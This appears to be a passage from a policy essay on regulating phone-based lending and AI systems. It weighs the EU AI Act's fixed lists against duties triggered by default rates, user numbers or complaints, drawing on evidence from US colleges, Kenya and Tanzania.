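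The AI Act's entry for credit gives less certainty than its defenders hope, because it leaves open questions about scorecards, pricing models and fraud checks. But the list could be made clearer without being abandoned. Like the list, a rule that no lender may call a borrower's contacts is fixed in advance, and it is much easier to apply than the entry for credit scoring.

EU lawmakers have already written one rule that goes beyond a system's intended purpose. Since 2 December 2026, the 2026 amendments have banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban covers systems built to produce such images. It also covers systems for which they are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", if the provider hasn't put reasonable safeguards in place and doesn't correct misuse that people report.

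A rule for lending software could follow the same pattern. Suppose a company sells lenders a system that copies address books and shows collectors the numbers. Harassment of relatives is a foreseeable result, whatever the system's stated purpose. The company would be liable unless it had added a safeguard, such as hiding each number until the person agreed to be a referee. However, lawmakers have to know about a harm before they can write such a rule, and adding the one on images took a new law.

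### Duties triggered by results

A rule based on outcomes would impose duties on a lender once a measured figure, such as its default rate, passed a threshold. The regulator wouldn't have to decide which software was responsible.

The United States has long used such a trigger for colleges. A college can lose access to federal student aid if 30% or more of its borrowers default within about three years of starting repayment, for three years in a row, or if more than 40% do so in a single year. Colleges responded partly by trying to lower their measured default rates. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that some consultants working for colleges encouraged struggling borrowers to postpone payments. This delayed many defaults until after the period that counted, while interest kept building up. Some community colleges stopped offering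 federal loans for fear of losing other aid, which hurt students who would have repaid.

Phone lenders could respond in similar ways. If the regulator counted loans unpaid after 90 days, a lender could offer a new loan on day 85 to pay off the old one. It could also refuse poorer applicants, who default more often even when the lender treats them well. A trigger based on default rates would therefore punish some careful lenders that serve risky customers.

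A trigger based on default rates would also miss some borrowers in serious trouble, because they always repay eventually. In the Tanzanian records that CGAP analysed with the Bank of Tanzania, about 3% of borrowers took five loans and repaid every one late. Including fees, they paid an average of more than 700% a year. A better measure would count people who repeatedly pay late, and a lender would find it hard to improve that figure without changing the loans themselves.

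The number of users is harder to manipulate. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to assess their risks and undergo audits once they have 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. A tenth of Kenya's adults is just under 3 million people. Fuliza is far above that, but a company the size of Whitepath is probably below it. A threshold based on user numbers would catch the products that led to most of the negative listings but miss many of the apps that harassed people.

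Complaints come closest to measuring harassment, but a regulator has to adjust them for the lender's size. The roughly 150 complaints against Whitepath would be 1.5 per 1,000 loans if the company had made 100,000 loans and 0.05 per 1,000 if it had made 3 million, and nobody outside the company seems to know which total is closer. Complaints also rise when a regulator becomes better known, and a lender that hides its name may receive few.

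#### Could Kenya have used a trigger in 2018?

By 2018, phone lending in Kenya was large enough for a trigger to matter, and there was evidence of trouble in Tanzania. Whether a trigger could have worked depends on who held the data at the time.

| Trigger | Records needed | Who held them in Kenya in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Default rate among new borrowers | Date, size and repayment of every loan, by lender | The lenders, and credit bureaus for banks and a few app lenders |
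| Repeated late payment | Payment dates and fees for each borrower | The lenders, and partly Safaricom |
| Number of borrowers | Customers of each lender | The lenders, and roughly Safaricom |
| Harassment complaints | Complaints by lender, and the number of loans each had made | Nobody |
| Hardship | Interviews with borrowers | Researchers, for a national sample but not for each lender |

The credit bureau records that MicroSave analysed in 2019 contained the data needed for a default trigger. The Central Bank supervised both the bureaus and the banks that made most of the loans, so it could have requested the same records. In them, 38% of digital borrowers had at least one bad loan, which would have exceeded almost any sensible threshold.

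The app lenders were the larger gap. CGAP noted that digital lenders typically reported either nothing or only their bad loans, so regulators couldn't see individual borrowers' total debt. Safaricom's M-Pesa records may have been the best alternative source, since the apps paid out loans and collected repayments through M-Pesa. The records should show which companies were lending, to how many people and how often customers repaid. They wouldn't show the terms of each loan, but the regulator could have used the records to find lenders that had never registered. Using them would have raised privacy problems because Kenya had no data protection law yet, though totals for each lender would probably have been enough.

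For harassment, a rule triggered by complaints would have needed a public office to take them first. Kenya did not yet have a Data Commissioner, and nobody was counting complaints. A man whose daughter-in-law had defaulted could complain to the lender that was calling him or leave a bad review in Google's app store.

Kenya now has most of the data needed to calculate a complaint rate for each licensed lender. The Data Commissioner receives complaints about individual lenders, and the Central Bank collects figures on the loans of every lender it licenses. If both offices published their figures by lender, anyone could calculate the rates, though they would still need a way to match app names to the companies behind them.
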